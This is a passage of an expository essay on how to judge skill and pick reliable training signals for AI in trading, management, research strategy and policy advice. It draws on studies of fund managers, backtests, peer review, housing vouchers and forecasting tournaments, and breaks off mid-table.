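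Suppose one manager can beat the market by 4 percentage points a year and another by 2, before costs. Both charge a 1% fee, and every billion dollars in a fund raises its trading costs by 1 percentage point. The first fund grows until 4 − 1 − q = 0, where q is its size in billions of dollars, so it reaches $3 billion. The second stops growing at $1 billion. Investors in both funds expect to match the market, but the better manager collects $30 million a year in fees and the other $10 million.

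Nobody knows a manager's ability at the start, so investors in the model revise their estimate after each year's results. The revision is

[ω / (γ + tω)] × r

where r is the fund's return above its benchmark in year t, γ measures how confident investors were at the start, and ω how reliable one year's result is. If managers' abilities have a standard deviation of 5 points and luck moves annual returns by 20, then γ = 1/5² and ω = 1/20². A return of 10 points above the benchmark raises the estimate by 0.59 points in the first year and 0.38 in the tenth. In the example above, it would attract about $590 million to a new fund and $380 million to a ten-year-old one.

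Berk and van Binsbergen (2014), in *Measuring Skill in the Mutual Fund Industry*, measure skill in dollars. They multiply a fund's size by its before-fee return above the benchmark and call the result value added. Peter Lynch, who ran Fidelity's Magellan fund, beat his benchmark by 2% a month in his first five years, on average assets of about $40 million. In his last five years he beat it by only 0.2% a month, but the fund had grown to over $10 billion. His value added had risen from less than $1 million a month to over $20 million, though someone who looked only at returns might think his luck had run out.

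Berk and van Binsbergen found that the average fund added $3.2 million a year, in 2000 dollars. The median fund lost about $20,000 a month, and only 43% of funds added value. The average was positive because skilled managers controlled most of the money. Differences between funds lasted for up to ten years, and a fund's current fee income predicted its future value added better than its past value added did.

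About half of the average fund's value added came from offering investors a wider mix of investments than the benchmark, Vanguard's index funds, did. The rest came from choosing shares and timing purchases. The study measures whole funds, so it can't separate a manager's talent from the help of analysts and traders.

Berk and Green's model of how investors move money between funds predicts that funds will match passive portfolios after costs. Fama and French reject most of the model's predictions about returns, and found that funds fell short of passive portfolios by roughly 1% a year in aggregate. Berk and van Binsbergen, who included funds that own foreign shares and used index funds available to investors at the time as their benchmark, found no significant shortfall. *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets (Revisited)* (Farnsworth, 2025) argues that the original model mishandles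 changes in fund size caused by investment returns.

The dispute affects whose decisions an AI developer should copy. If Berk and Green are right, a fund's size may be a better guide to its manager's skill than its recent returns are. A developer who chose managers by fund size would be relying on the judgement of investors, who may also respond to advertising.

### Backtests and overfitting

Instead of waiting for results, a developer can test a strategy on old prices, which is called backtesting. A backtest costs little and takes seconds, so a computer can test thousands of strategies. For example, a strategy might be to buy a share whenever its average price over the past m days exceeds its average over the past n days, and a program can test every combination of m and n.

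The best result from such a search will usually look good even if every strategy is worthless. Bailey and colleagues show that the highest Sharpe ratio expected from N independent strategies with no skill, tested on y years of data, is approximately

[(1 − γ)·Z⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ·Z⁻¹(1 − 1/(N·e))] / √y

In this formula, γ is the Euler–Mascheroni constant, about 0.577, and e is about 2.718. A share p of a standard bell curve lies below Z⁻¹(p). For ten strategies and one year of data, the two values of Z⁻¹ are 1.28 and 1.79, so the expected maximum is 0.423 × 1.28 + 0.577 × 1.79 ≈ 1.57.

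| Worthless strategies tried | Best Sharpe ratio, one year of data | Best Sharpe ratio, five years of data |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.57 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 2.53 | 1.13 |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 1.46 |

An investor who sees only the winning backtest can't tell which row applies, because researchers rarely report how many strategies they tried. Setting aside some of the data for a final test doesn't fully solve the problem, since a researcher can keep testing strategies on it until one passes. Bailey and colleagues praise Leinweber and Sisk, who presented a strategy at a conference and announced that they would publish its results on new data six months later. This approach prevents researchers from adjusting the strategy afterwards, but they have to wait for new data, which a backtest avoids.

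Reinforcement learning on backtest profits is the same kind of search. A model that makes a million attempts can find patterns that existed only in the old prices, and training would reward it for using them. The formula assumes independent strategies, so it overstates the danger when many attempts are nearly identical.

Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues (2016), in *All that Glitters Is Not Gold*, compared backtests with later results for 888 strategies from Quantopian, a website where people wrote and tested trading programs. The backtest Sharpe ratio explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later performance. Strategies that their creators had backtested more often fell further short of their backtests, which is consistent with overfitting.

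The backtests may have contained information despite the weak correlation. Some strategies had only about six months of later results, and a Sharpe ratio measured over six months has a standard error of about 1.4. If the strategies' true ratios had a standard deviation of 0.5, even those true ratios would explain only 11% of the variation in six-month ratios.

### Language models as traders

Backtests are even less reliable when they use language models, because the models' training data may include the outcomes. *The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) found that models could recall exact values of economic and financial data from before their training cutoff. Telling a model to ignore information from after a given date did not stop it from using what it had memorized. Hiding company names gave little protection, since the models could often identify a company from the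 remaining details.

A longer test can expose some of the exaggeration. In *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (2025), Li, Kim and colleagues retested published strategies over about two decades and more than 100 shares. The advantages reported in earlier, narrower tests largely disappeared. The models were too cautious in rising markets and took too much risk in falling ones.

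Live trading prevents leakage because nobody knows future prices, but it takes a long time to produce a clear ranking. In October 2025, Nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency derivatives in a contest called Alpha Arena. After about two and a half weeks, Alibaba's Qwen3 Max had gained about 22% and OpenAI's GPT-5 had lost more than 60%. Over 17 days, a trader would need an annualised Sharpe ratio of about 9 to expect a t-statistic of 2. The luckiest of six unskilled, independent traders would have an expected ratio of nearly 6. Large losses can still show that a model took reckless risks, which an experienced trader could confirm by reading its orders.

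Running many copies of each model would show how consistently it behaves, but all the copies would face the same market. A model that tends to buy risky assets could outperform the others in every run during a boom. Developers would need to test each model over several market periods, and they would probably have replaced it by the time they finished.

### Executives and chance

Chief executives make fewer independent decisions than traders, and their companies' profits also depend on employees, competitors and the economy. Researchers have tried to isolate the executive's effect by measuring how much of the variation in profits is associated with who was in charge. Chance alone can make this share look large. If annual profits were pure noise and each executive served five years, differences between executives' averages would appear to explain about 20% of the variation.

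*The Use of Variance Decomposition in the Investigation of CEO Effects* (Fitza, 2014) uses simulations to argue that chance accounted for much of the CEO effect in earlier studies. *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance* (Quigley and Graffin, 2017) disputes Fitza's data and methods. The researchers agreed on what profit meant but disagreed about how much of it to credit to the chief executive.

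*Managing with Style* (Bertrand and Schoar, 2003) followed executives who moved between companies and found that they kept recognisable habits, such as a preference for acquisitions or for little debt. But a board may hire someone because it already wants to make acquisitions. *Managers with and without Style* (Fee, Hadlock and Pierce, 2013) examined departures that boards had not chosen, such as deaths, and found no unusually large changes in company policy afterwards.

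Illness allows another comparison because boards don't control when it happens. In *Do CEOs Matter?*, Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon found that profits fell at Danish companies when the chief executive was in hospital, but found no similar effect when other senior managers were. This is good evidence that chief executives matter, but it doesn't show which of them make better decisions.

### A randomised trial of management

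Researchers can test some management advice directly. For *Does Management Matter?* (2013), Bloom, Eifert and colleagues recruited 17 Indian textile firms and randomly chose which would receive extensive help from a consulting firm. The consultants spent a month diagnosing problems at every plant in the experiment. At 14 plants, they stayed another four months to help introduce 38 practices, such as recording defects, maintaining machines on a schedule and tracking stock. The other six received only the diagnosis.

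Productivity at the plants with extra help rose 17% in the first year, compared with the others. The firms made similar products, and the researchers could measure output, defects and stock every week. This made the results clearer than annual profits would have been, although 20 plants in one industry is a small sample. When researchers returned about nine years later, the plants had dropped roughly half of the practices they had adopted but were still better managed than the comparison group.

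The trial gives an AI developer a list of practices with evidence that they work, which a successful executive's memoir can't provide. Experts could turn the list into a rubric for judging advice to similar factories. The rubric couldn't show how much each practice contributed, because the consultants introduced them together. It would also be of little use to a company deciding whether to buy a competitor, since the company can't repeat that decision many times, with and without the purchase, and compare the results.

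### Ratings for trading, investing and management

A high-frequency trading firm can score a model on its profits, but it needs specialists to build realistic simulations and to check for a risk of rare, large losses that those profits don't show. Long-term investors and executives would have to contribute more of their reasoning, and their past success is weak evidence that the reasoning is worth copying.

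| Work | Cost | Delay | Contestability |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-frequency trading | Very low per trade, but high for a realistic simulation | Seconds per trade, days or weeks to detect skill | Low |
| Long-term investing | Very low for reading returns, high for separating skill from luck | Years per investment, often decades to detect skill | Low for profit, high for skill |
| Routine factory management | High, because a fair test needs many plants and random assignment | Months to years | Low to moderate |
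| General management | Very high, because similar decisions are rare | Years, and often no clear answer | High |

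## Duplicate reviews, citations and hindsight in research

Research strategy means choosing which problems to work on and which approaches to try. Like a company deciding on an acquisition, a laboratory can rarely compare the direction it chose with the one it turned down, so researchers have instead tested the people who judge research. In peer review, experts in a field assess papers for publication or proposals for funding. If two groups of experts often disagree about the same work, one group's approval is weak evidence that the work is good.

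### Two committees for the same paper

In 2014, Cortes and Lawrence, the programme chairs of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, picked about 10% of the 1,678 submissions at random and sent each to two independent committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) describes the experiment. The 2021 chairs repeated it without telling the committees that some papers had duplicates. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports the results and compares them with those of 2014.

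If two committees each accept a share p of papers at random, they will disagree on a share 2p(1 − p) of the papers. At an acceptance rate of 25%, that is 37.5%.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected by chance | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Kappa | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |

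The 2021 figures include 118 papers that their authors withdrew after the first reviews, and count them as agreements. Excluding them makes little difference, raising disagreement to 26.6% and lowering kappa to 0.31.

Many of the disagreements were small. When the organisers showed senior reviewers the other committee's reviews, 48% of the responses described the paper as borderline. Another 45% stood by their own committee, and only 7% thought the other committee was right. But on 24 papers, the two committees were each unanimous but reached opposite verdicts. The committees also had trouble identifying the best work. One chose 29 papers for special presentation and the other chose 25. Only three papers were on both lists, compared with about one expected by chance.

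Cortes and Lawrence estimated how much of the disagreement came from personal opinion. They divided each score into the paper's quality as all reviewers saw it, the reviewer's general harshness, and the reviewer's own opinion of that paper. The variances were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. Personal opinion therefore accounted for half of the variation that remained after correcting for harshness.

Such experiments take a lot of extra work, and the 2021 one added about 10% to the committees' workload. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) instead used public scores from another machine-learning conference, ICLR, to simulate second committees. It estimated disagreement at 20–25%, with no robust trend between 2017 and 2025. This may be too low, because the same method gave 21.9% for conditions like those at NeurIPS in 2021, where the real figure was 26.6%.

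Reviewing a grant proposal is closer to research strategy than reviewing a paper is, because grant reviewers have to judge a plan, while paper reviewers already know how the research turned out.

### Agreement about research plans

In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) recreated the review process of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They had 43 reviewers rate 25 real applications and write critiques of them, then estimated inter-rater reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between applications. Random scores would give a reliability of 0. *When zero may not be zero* (Erosheva, Martinková and Lee, 2021) reports that the estimate was exactly 0, with a 95% confidence interval up to 0.14.

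University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* explains that each reviewer was consistent, but different reviewers converted the same number of weaknesses into different scores. A model could therefore learn to imitate one reviewer's scoring quite well and still produce scores that differ from another reviewer's.

Discussion increased agreement within panels but not between them. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, another statistic that corrects for chance. It was 0.08 among individual reviewers before discussion. Afterward it was 0.67 within panels but −0.05 between panels, so one panel's verdict didn't predict another's.

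All 25 applications in the study by Pier and colleagues had eventually won funding, which makes agreement look worse than it is across all applications. This effect is called range restriction. Judges who can easily tell a trained singer from a beginner may still disagree about the finalists in a competition. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee demonstrated the effect in *Local versus global inter-rater reliability for evaluating the internal validity*, using 72 biomedical proposals, each with three reviewers. Reliability for a single reviewer was 0.37 across all the proposals but close to zero among the best ones.

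Averaging several reviewers helps. If one reviewer has a reliability of r, the average of n reviewers has a reliability of

n·r / (1 + (n − 1)·r).

If the correlation between two reviewers' scores is 0.37, the average of three reviewers' scores has a reliability of 0.64. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) found average reliabilities of 0.50 to 0.65 in 134,991 reviews for four Norwegian funders. They calculate that, at the levels of agreement found in earlier studies, it would take 6 to 15 reviewers per application to reach 0.75, a common standard for good reliability. An AI developer who wanted reliable labels for research proposals might need to pay that many experts for each proposal.

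Reviewers can therefore separate strong proposals from weak ones to some extent. But a good laboratory usually has to choose among several strong options, and reviewers agree least about those.

### Whether scores predict later impact

Agreement between reviewers doesn't show that they were right. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that accepted papers according to the number of references would be consistent but not correct. So, seven years after the 2014 conference, they counted how many later papers had cited each paper. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between reviewers' scores and citations was 0.05, with a standard error of 0.05. They also traced 680 of the 1,264 rejected papers, many of which had appeared elsewhere. The correlation among these was 0.22, so reviewers were somewhat better at recognising weak papers than at ranking good ones. One rejected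 paper received more citations than all but two of the accepted papers.

Li and Agha (2015), reprinted with notes in Science in the Classroom's *Does peer review choose the best science?*, reached a more favourable conclusion about grants. They studied 137,215 NIH grants funded between 1980 and 2008, each with a percentile score where lower was better. They compared grants that the same committee had reviewed in the same year, and allowed for the applicant's publications, previous grants and institution. A score one standard deviation worse, or about 10 percentile points, predicted 15% fewer citations and 7% fewer publications. Reviewers therefore seem to have learned something from the proposals that they could not have learned from the applicants' CVs.

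Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, because the NIH now seldom funds anything worse. Scores explained only about 1% of the variation in productivity. A randomly chosen grant from the more-cited half would have a better score than one from the less-cited half only about 54% of the time. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect score of zero, 17% produced no citations.

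These findings conflict less than they appear to. The average grant in Li and Agha's data led to 291 citations, with a standard deviation of 574. Fifteen percent of the average is 44 citations, or 0.08 standard deviations. If the relationship is linear, an effect of that size explains about 0.6% of the variation. An agency that funds thousands of grants can gain a lot of citations by following the scores, but the scores are of little use for choosing between two good proposals. The NeurIPS result is also compatible with a weak relationship, since 414 papers are too few to reliably distinguish a correlation of 0.09 from zero.

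Range restriction affects these correlations too. Lindner and Nakamura (2015), in *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*, illustrate it with a selection test for pilots. The test's correlation with success in training was 0.64 among all applicants, but only 0.18 among the 13% with the best scores. The standard correction is

R = r·k / √(1 − r² + r²·k²),

where r is the correlation in the selected group, R is the correlation among all applicants, and k is the standard deviation of all scores divided by that of the selected group's scores. Fang and colleagues' figures imply a correlation of about 0.09. Percentile scores vary about five times as much across all applications as they do among the top 20%, so R would be about 0.4. This is probably too high, because the correction assumes that the same straight line continues through the whole range, and Li and Agha found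 that the relationship weakened among grants with worse scores.

### What citations leave out

Counting citations is cheap and objective, but slow. A paper usually needs several years to collect enough citations for a useful comparison, and some important papers need decades. Ke and colleagues (2015) searched millions of papers for "sleeping beauties", which receive little attention for a long time before their citations surge. They compared each paper's yearly citations with a straight line from its publication to its peak year. Papers ranked higher the longer and further they stayed below the line. One example is the 1935 paper on quantum mechanics by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen, whose citations took off in the 1990s, so a seven-year follow-up would not have shown its importance.

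Raw citation counts also can't be compared fairly across fields or periods. A hundred citations may be ordinary in one field and exceptional in another, and Fang and colleagues cite evidence that the average number of citations per paper roughly doubled between 1980 and 2004. Li and Agha reduced this problem by comparing grants within the same committee and year.

Even within one field, a highly cited paper may be wrong. Lindner and Nakamura argue that scientists often cite papers to persuade readers, and that studies with striking positive results attract more citations than equally relevant studies with weak or negative ones. Scientists who need citations therefore have a reason to run many small studies and publish the most striking results. They can also cite their own earlier papers or arrange for colleagues to do so. A replication that exposes a false result may be more valuable to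 the field than the original paper but receive fewer citations.

### Projects that nobody runs

Better measures of impact would still cover only the projects that went ahead. Suppose a funder receives 100 proposals and supports 20, of which 5 lead to important discoveries. If 20 of the 80 rejected projects would also have led to important discoveries, the reviewers did no better than a lottery, because the success rate is 25% in both groups. If only 4 would have, the rate among rejected projects is 5%, and the reviewers did much better than a lottery. The funder's records would be the same in either case. This is the selective labels problem again, and it makes hindsight a poor way to judge research strategy.

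The few low-scoring projects that receive money don't show how a typical rejected project would have turned out. In Lindner and Nakamura's data from 2007 and 2008, the NIH funded about one in 32 applications with scores between 35 and 40. Officials chose the ones they thought most promising and often negotiated changes before funding them. Li and Agha found that the roughly 1% of funded grants with scores worse than 50 did better than their scores implied, which shows that officials could find exceptions.

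Rejected papers are easier to follow than rejected proposals because the research is already finished and the authors can publish it elsewhere. For proposals, Lindner and Nakamura say that a proper test would require funding projects at random across the whole range of scores. A funder would have to spend part of its budget on proposals that reviewers thought were poor. Fang and colleagues suggest the cheaper option of identifying the top 20% of proposals and choosing among them by lottery. This would help show whether scores matter among strong proposals, but provide no evidence about the other 80%.

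Hindsight can also mislead about a single decision, as it can when a plaintiff turns down a settlement. A $1 million project with a 10% chance of a result worth $50 million is a sensible gamble, but nine times out of ten it will look like a waste of money. A model trained only on successful projects would have the opposite problem, because its training data would include the lucky gambles but none of the similar ones that failed.

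### Machine ideas before and after execution

Researchers can learn more about an idea by carrying it out. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), Si and colleagues recruited 43 expert researchers and randomly assigned each an idea from either a human expert or a language model. In an earlier study, reviewers had rated the model's ideas as more novel than the experts' ideas. This time, reviewers also scored the finished projects. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) lists the average changes:

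| Measure | Change for model ideas | Change for human ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

Before the projects began, reviewers expected the model's ideas to be more effective, scoring them 6.00 on average against 4.83 for the human ideas. Afterwards, the model's ideas scored 4.13 and the human ideas 4.78, a difference that was not statistically significant. The evidence that the model's scores fell is stronger than the evidence that the human ideas were better.

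The experiment shows that a panel can initially favour the wrong set of ideas. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the model's ideas went to weaker researchers. But the final scores are still reviewers' opinions, and a disappointing project may lead to something important later. Newer models may also propose better ideas.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), by Kirgis and colleagues, tested more of the research process. The researchers gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing power. The papers' original authors graded the results. The agents completed all the engineering without human help but could not make substantial progress on the research questions.

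The original authors were unusually well qualified to judge because they had spent a long time on the same questions, but they may have been biased towards their own approach. Two papers are also too few to estimate how often agents fail. The method would be hard to use for training because each test needs an unpublished paper and authors willing to grade the answers. Once the paper is public, later models may have been trained on its findings.

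### Training a model on research taste

Researchers often call the ability to choose promising problems "research taste". *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) describes an attempt to teach it to AI models. The researchers first used citation data to train a model called Scientific Judge to assess the potential impact of research. They then trained a second model, Scientific Thinker, to propose ideas, using Scientific Judge's assessments as the reward.

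Scientific Judge also worked for papers from later years and from fields outside its training data. It kept its advantage when the researchers compared papers with similar topics, publication dates, authors and institutions, so it had learned more than to favour famous laboratories or popular fields. This is good evidence that a model can predict some of what the research community will cite.

The evidence that Scientific Thinker has good taste is weaker. Its ideas received higher ratings for potential impact than those of strong language models, but Si and colleagues found that such ratings can fall sharply once someone does the research. Scientific Thinker is also rewarded in the same way as a scientist who needs citations, so it might learn to propose fashionable projects with striking results. Neither model could learn from citation data about projects that nobody carried out.

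*TIGER* (2026) aims to tailor ideas to researchers' taste. A developer can check the match fairly easily by asking the researcher, but a good match doesn't show that the researcher has good taste.

Experimental results would give a more direct reward. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* lists this as an open problem from Si and colleagues' work: training models to predict how an idea will turn out, and using the results of completed experiments to improve later ideas. In machine learning, a computer can often run a small experiment in hours, so a model could test many ideas. However, the reward would favour ideas that show results quickly, and a research direction may need years of failed experiments before it works.

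Experts are needed here to decide which quick results are worth pursuing. They can also explain why they would choose one project over another, ideally before anyone knows the results. A developer could then compare their predictions with what happened, at least for the projects that went ahead.

### Ratings for experiments and research directions

| Work | Cost | Delay | Contestability |
|---|---|---|---|
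| Running a defined experiment | Low for a small experiment on a computer, high for one with patients or special equipment | Minutes to years | Low for whether it followed the plan, moderate for what the result means |
| Choosing a research direction | Very high, because a fair test would also have to fund the rejected alternatives | Years to decades | High, especially among strong proposals |

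## Forecasting tournaments and repeated analyses in policy advice

Governments, like research funders, rarely find out what the option they rejected would have done. A national policy usually applies to everyone at once, so there is nobody to compare with. Suppose unemployment falls from 6% to 5% after a tax cut. If it would have fallen to 4.5% without the cut, the cut did harm, but the published figures show only the fall. Policies also take years to work, and people dispute both what a policy did and whether it was worth doing. Advisers are easier to check when they predict specific events by a set date, because anyone can then score the prediction.

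### Waiting for the results of a housing experiment

Random assignment provides the missing comparison but does not shorten the wait for results. The US Congress authorised the Moving to Opportunity experiment in 1992. According to HUD's *The Moving to Opportunity for Fair Housing Demonstration Program Final Impacts Evaluation*, the department wanted to test whether vouchers could improve the lives of families in public housing in very poor neighbourhoods. Between 1994 and 1998, it enrolled 4,604 families in five cities and randomly assigned them to three groups. One group got counselling and a rent voucher that, for the first year, they could use only in areas with a poverty rate below 10%. Another got an ordinary voucher, and the third got no voucher.

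*Long-Term Neighborhood Effects on Low-Income Families* (Ludwig, Duncan and colleagues, 2013) found that 10 to 15 years later the experiment had improved adults' physical and mental health but had no detectable effect on their economic outcomes. At that point, an adviser who wanted to raise earnings would have had good reason to recommend something else.

Chetty, Hendren and Katz (2016), in *The Effects of Exposure to Better Neighborhoods on Children*, then used tax records up to 2012 and separated the children by age. When families were offered the restricted voucher, their children who were under 13 at the start earned $1,624 a year more in their mid-twenties than the group without vouchers. Because 48% of these families used the voucher, the effect on children who moved was about twice as large ($3,477, or 31%). Children who were 13 to 18 at the start earned $967 less and adults $354 less,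 but neither difference was statistically significant.

Chetty and colleagues also showed why earlier researchers had missed the gain:

| Children and earnings included | Effect of the voucher offer | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Under 13 at the start, earnings at 24 or older, 2008–2012 | $1,624 | $662 |
| The same children, 2008 only | $1,841 | $1,340 |
| Children of all ages, earnings at 24 or older, 2008–2012 | $303 | $578 |
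| Under 13 at the start, earnings at 16 to 21 | −$31 | $230 |

The 2008 estimate was higher than the later one, but it came from 552 yearly earnings records instead of 8,420, so the difference could easily have been luck. Earnings before the age of 22 were a poor surrogate, since the benefit appeared only after the children had finished their education.

The gain for young children is unlikely to be a chance result of testing many subgroups. Chetty and colleagues had predicted the age pattern from a separate study of more than five million families, and the result held after a correction for all the main subgroups that researchers had examined.

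The experiment leaves some of an adviser's questions unanswered. Children who moved earlier also spent longer in the new neighbourhood, so the data can't show whether the extra years helped or whether moving is less disruptive for a young child. A national programme might also raise rents in the areas that families moved to, which an experiment with a few thousand families would hardly do. The estimate that a move adds about $302,000 to a child's lifetime earnings assumes that the earnings gains seen in the mid-twenties will last.

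### Different answers from the same data

Most policy questions have not been tested in a randomised trial, so analysts have to make more choices themselves, such as which countries to compare and which other influences to adjust for. Breznau and colleagues (2022), in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis reveals a hidden universe of uncertainty*, tested how much these choices matter. They gave 73 research teams the same survey data from many countries and asked them to test the hypothesis that more immigration reduces public support for social policies. The teams' estimates ranged from large negative effects to large positive ones.

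The organisers recorded the teams' decisions to find out why their results differed. In a 2021 preprint, 107 of these decisions together explained at most 2.6% of the variation in the estimated effects. According to the published abstract, more than 95% remained unexplained, and the researchers' expertise and prior beliefs barely predicted their results. A government therefore couldn't have predicted a team's answer from its credentials, or assumed that two teams with no political bias would agree.

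It took 161 researchers to expose the disagreement about this one hypothesis, whereas a government often commissions a single study. Averaging many analyses would give a steadier answer but wouldn't remove mistakes that the analyses share. The hypothesis was also broad, which left much room for interpretation. Analysts of a randomised trial have less room. When Chetty and colleagues grouped the children as earlier researchers had, they also found no effect.

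### Agreeing on the effects but not on success

Two advisers can accept every estimate from Moving to Opportunity and still disagree about whether it succeeded. Suppose a family has an eight-year-old and a fifteen-year-old, and the estimates imply that the younger child will later earn $1,624 a year more and the older $967 a year less. One adviser adds these up and finds a gain of $657 a year. The other counts a dollar lost by one child twice as much as a dollar gained by another, which gives $1,624 − 2 × $967 = −$310. A third might ignore the children's earnings and call the programme a success because the parents' health improved.

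A government could settle the matter for its own advisers by announcing its goals and their relative weights in advance. But politicians may prefer to keep goals vague, because supporters often want the same policy for different reasons, and a new government with other goals may be in office when the results arrive.

This also affects how developers should interpret agreement among experts. Advisers with similar politics might rate policy memos very consistently because they want the same things. A model trained on their ratings would learn those goals along with any knowledge they have of what works.

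### How to score a forecast

Forecasts are much easier to check because the forecaster commits to a probability for a defined event by a fixed date. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an 80% chance that parliament will pass a bill by June scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it passes and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't.

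The Brier score is a "proper" scoring rule, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they really believe. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance is 70% and reports q. Her expected score is

0.7 × (1 − q)² + 0.3 × q².

A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely expects a squared error of 0.21 if she reports 70%, 0.25 if she reports 50%, and 0.30 if she claims to be certain it will happen. If the organisers used the plain difference between forecast and outcome instead of its square, she would expect an error of 0.42 for reporting 70% and 0.30 for claiming certainty, so she could improve her expected score by exaggerating.

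As with trial verdicts, it takes many scores to separate skill from luck. Someone who always answers 50% will average exactly 0.25.

### Experts, superforecasters and AI

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics over about two decades. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that the average expert did little better than chance and worse than simple rules that extended past trends. Experts who drew on many ideas did better than those who applied one big theory. Experts whose forecasts failed often argued that they had been nearly right, or right but too early. Distant political events offer few of the valid cues that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary for expert intuition.

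Later tournaments used precise questions with deadlines, which made wrong forecasts harder to excuse. In a tournament that a US intelligence research agency began in 2011, Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and their colleagues recruited thousands of volunteers and identified the best 2% as "superforecasters". According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters could predict which events would happen as reliably 300 days ahead as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead. Forecasting skill is therefore real and measurable, but 300 days is short compared with the wait for results from Moving to Opportunity.

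AI systems have recently caught up with superforecasters, or nearly so. ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, tests forecasts of data series such as share prices and of events listed on prediction platforms. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported that superforecasters outperformed the best model, GPT-4.5, with a Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101. By July 2026, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

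That comparison is indirect, because the superforecasters last took part in 2024 and the institute had to extrapolate their performance to newer questions. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) had argued in April that claims of parity relied on the data questions, which suit AI best. On events from prediction platforms, superforecasters still beat the best AI, scoring 0.039 against 0.059 (lower is better). Good Judgment has an interest in the result because it sells superforecasters' predictions. By July, one AI system ranked ahead of superforecasters on those events too.

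Direct contests between AI and human forecasters show similar results. In September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting competition, for the first time, although the human entrants were not necessarily the world's best. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. A bot team's score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probability it gave the actual result and the probability the professionals gave it. The average score was −20 in the second quarter of 2025, so the professionals typically gave the actual result about 22% more probability than the bots did. In summer 2026 the average was −0.26, or about 0.3% more.

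The latest difference was far from significant (p = 0.935), but this doesn't prove that the teams were equal, because the p-value implies a margin of error of about six points either way. Four of the ten professionals also beat every individual bot.

### Training on resolved questions

Forecasting lets developers automatically check a model's answers to questions about politics and economics. As with old court judgments, they can avoid waiting for outcomes by using past events, provided that the model has had no access to the results. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 5,120 yes-or-no questions whose answers emerged after its original training data ended. They gave the model only news from before each prediction date and used a separate model, with access to later news, to determine what had happened.

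The trained model made four attempts at each question, and the reward for each was the logarithm of the probability it had given to the actual result, which is also a proper scoring rule. Suppose the attempts give probabilities of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, and the event happens. The rewards are −1.61, −0.92, −0.51 and −0.22, with an average of −0.81. Training makes the last two attempts more likely because their rewards are above the average. The 80% forecast may have scored best by luck, but over thousands of questions overconfidence loses more reward than it gains.

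Training improved the model's Brier score from 0.247 to 0.179 on 293 questions that people had written for Metaculus. The original model did hardly better than answering 50% every time. The trained version beat a model about seven times its size, which scored 0.211. But Turtel and colleagues discarded training questions that the separate model couldn't resolve with confidence, and the longest forecasts covered only several weeks. The training therefore left out the disputed and distant outcomes that make policy advice hard to check.

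Other researchers have extended the method in several directions:

- *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes how to generate large numbers of training questions from daily news, including ones that need more than a yes or no.
- In *FutureWorld* (2026), models predict events that are still open. The system stores each attempt and calculates the reward when the result arrives, so it can't leak into the training data. The models improved over successive days of training.
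- Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, trained a model to search for evidence as well as to forecast, and scored it at several dates before each event. They also showed that a common way of rescaling rewards can distort the probabilities a model learns to report when a question has more than two possible answers.

Developers therefore need few experts to label outcomes or write routine questions. They have more use for experts who can identify which events would show whether a policy is working.

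### From a forecast to advice

A government needs to know what will happen under each option, but an accurate forecast doesn't necessarily help it choose. The blog post *The AI Forecasting Agenda* distinguishes conditional forecasts, which predict an outcome in cases where a policy is adopted, from causal ones, which predict the difference the policy makes.

Suppose a recession threatens in half of all years. Governments adopt a job programme in 80% of those years and in 20% of the others. The table shows how often unemployment rises:

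| | Recession threatens | No recession threatens | All years |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the programme | 60% | 10% | 50% |
| Without the programme | 70% | 20% | 30% |

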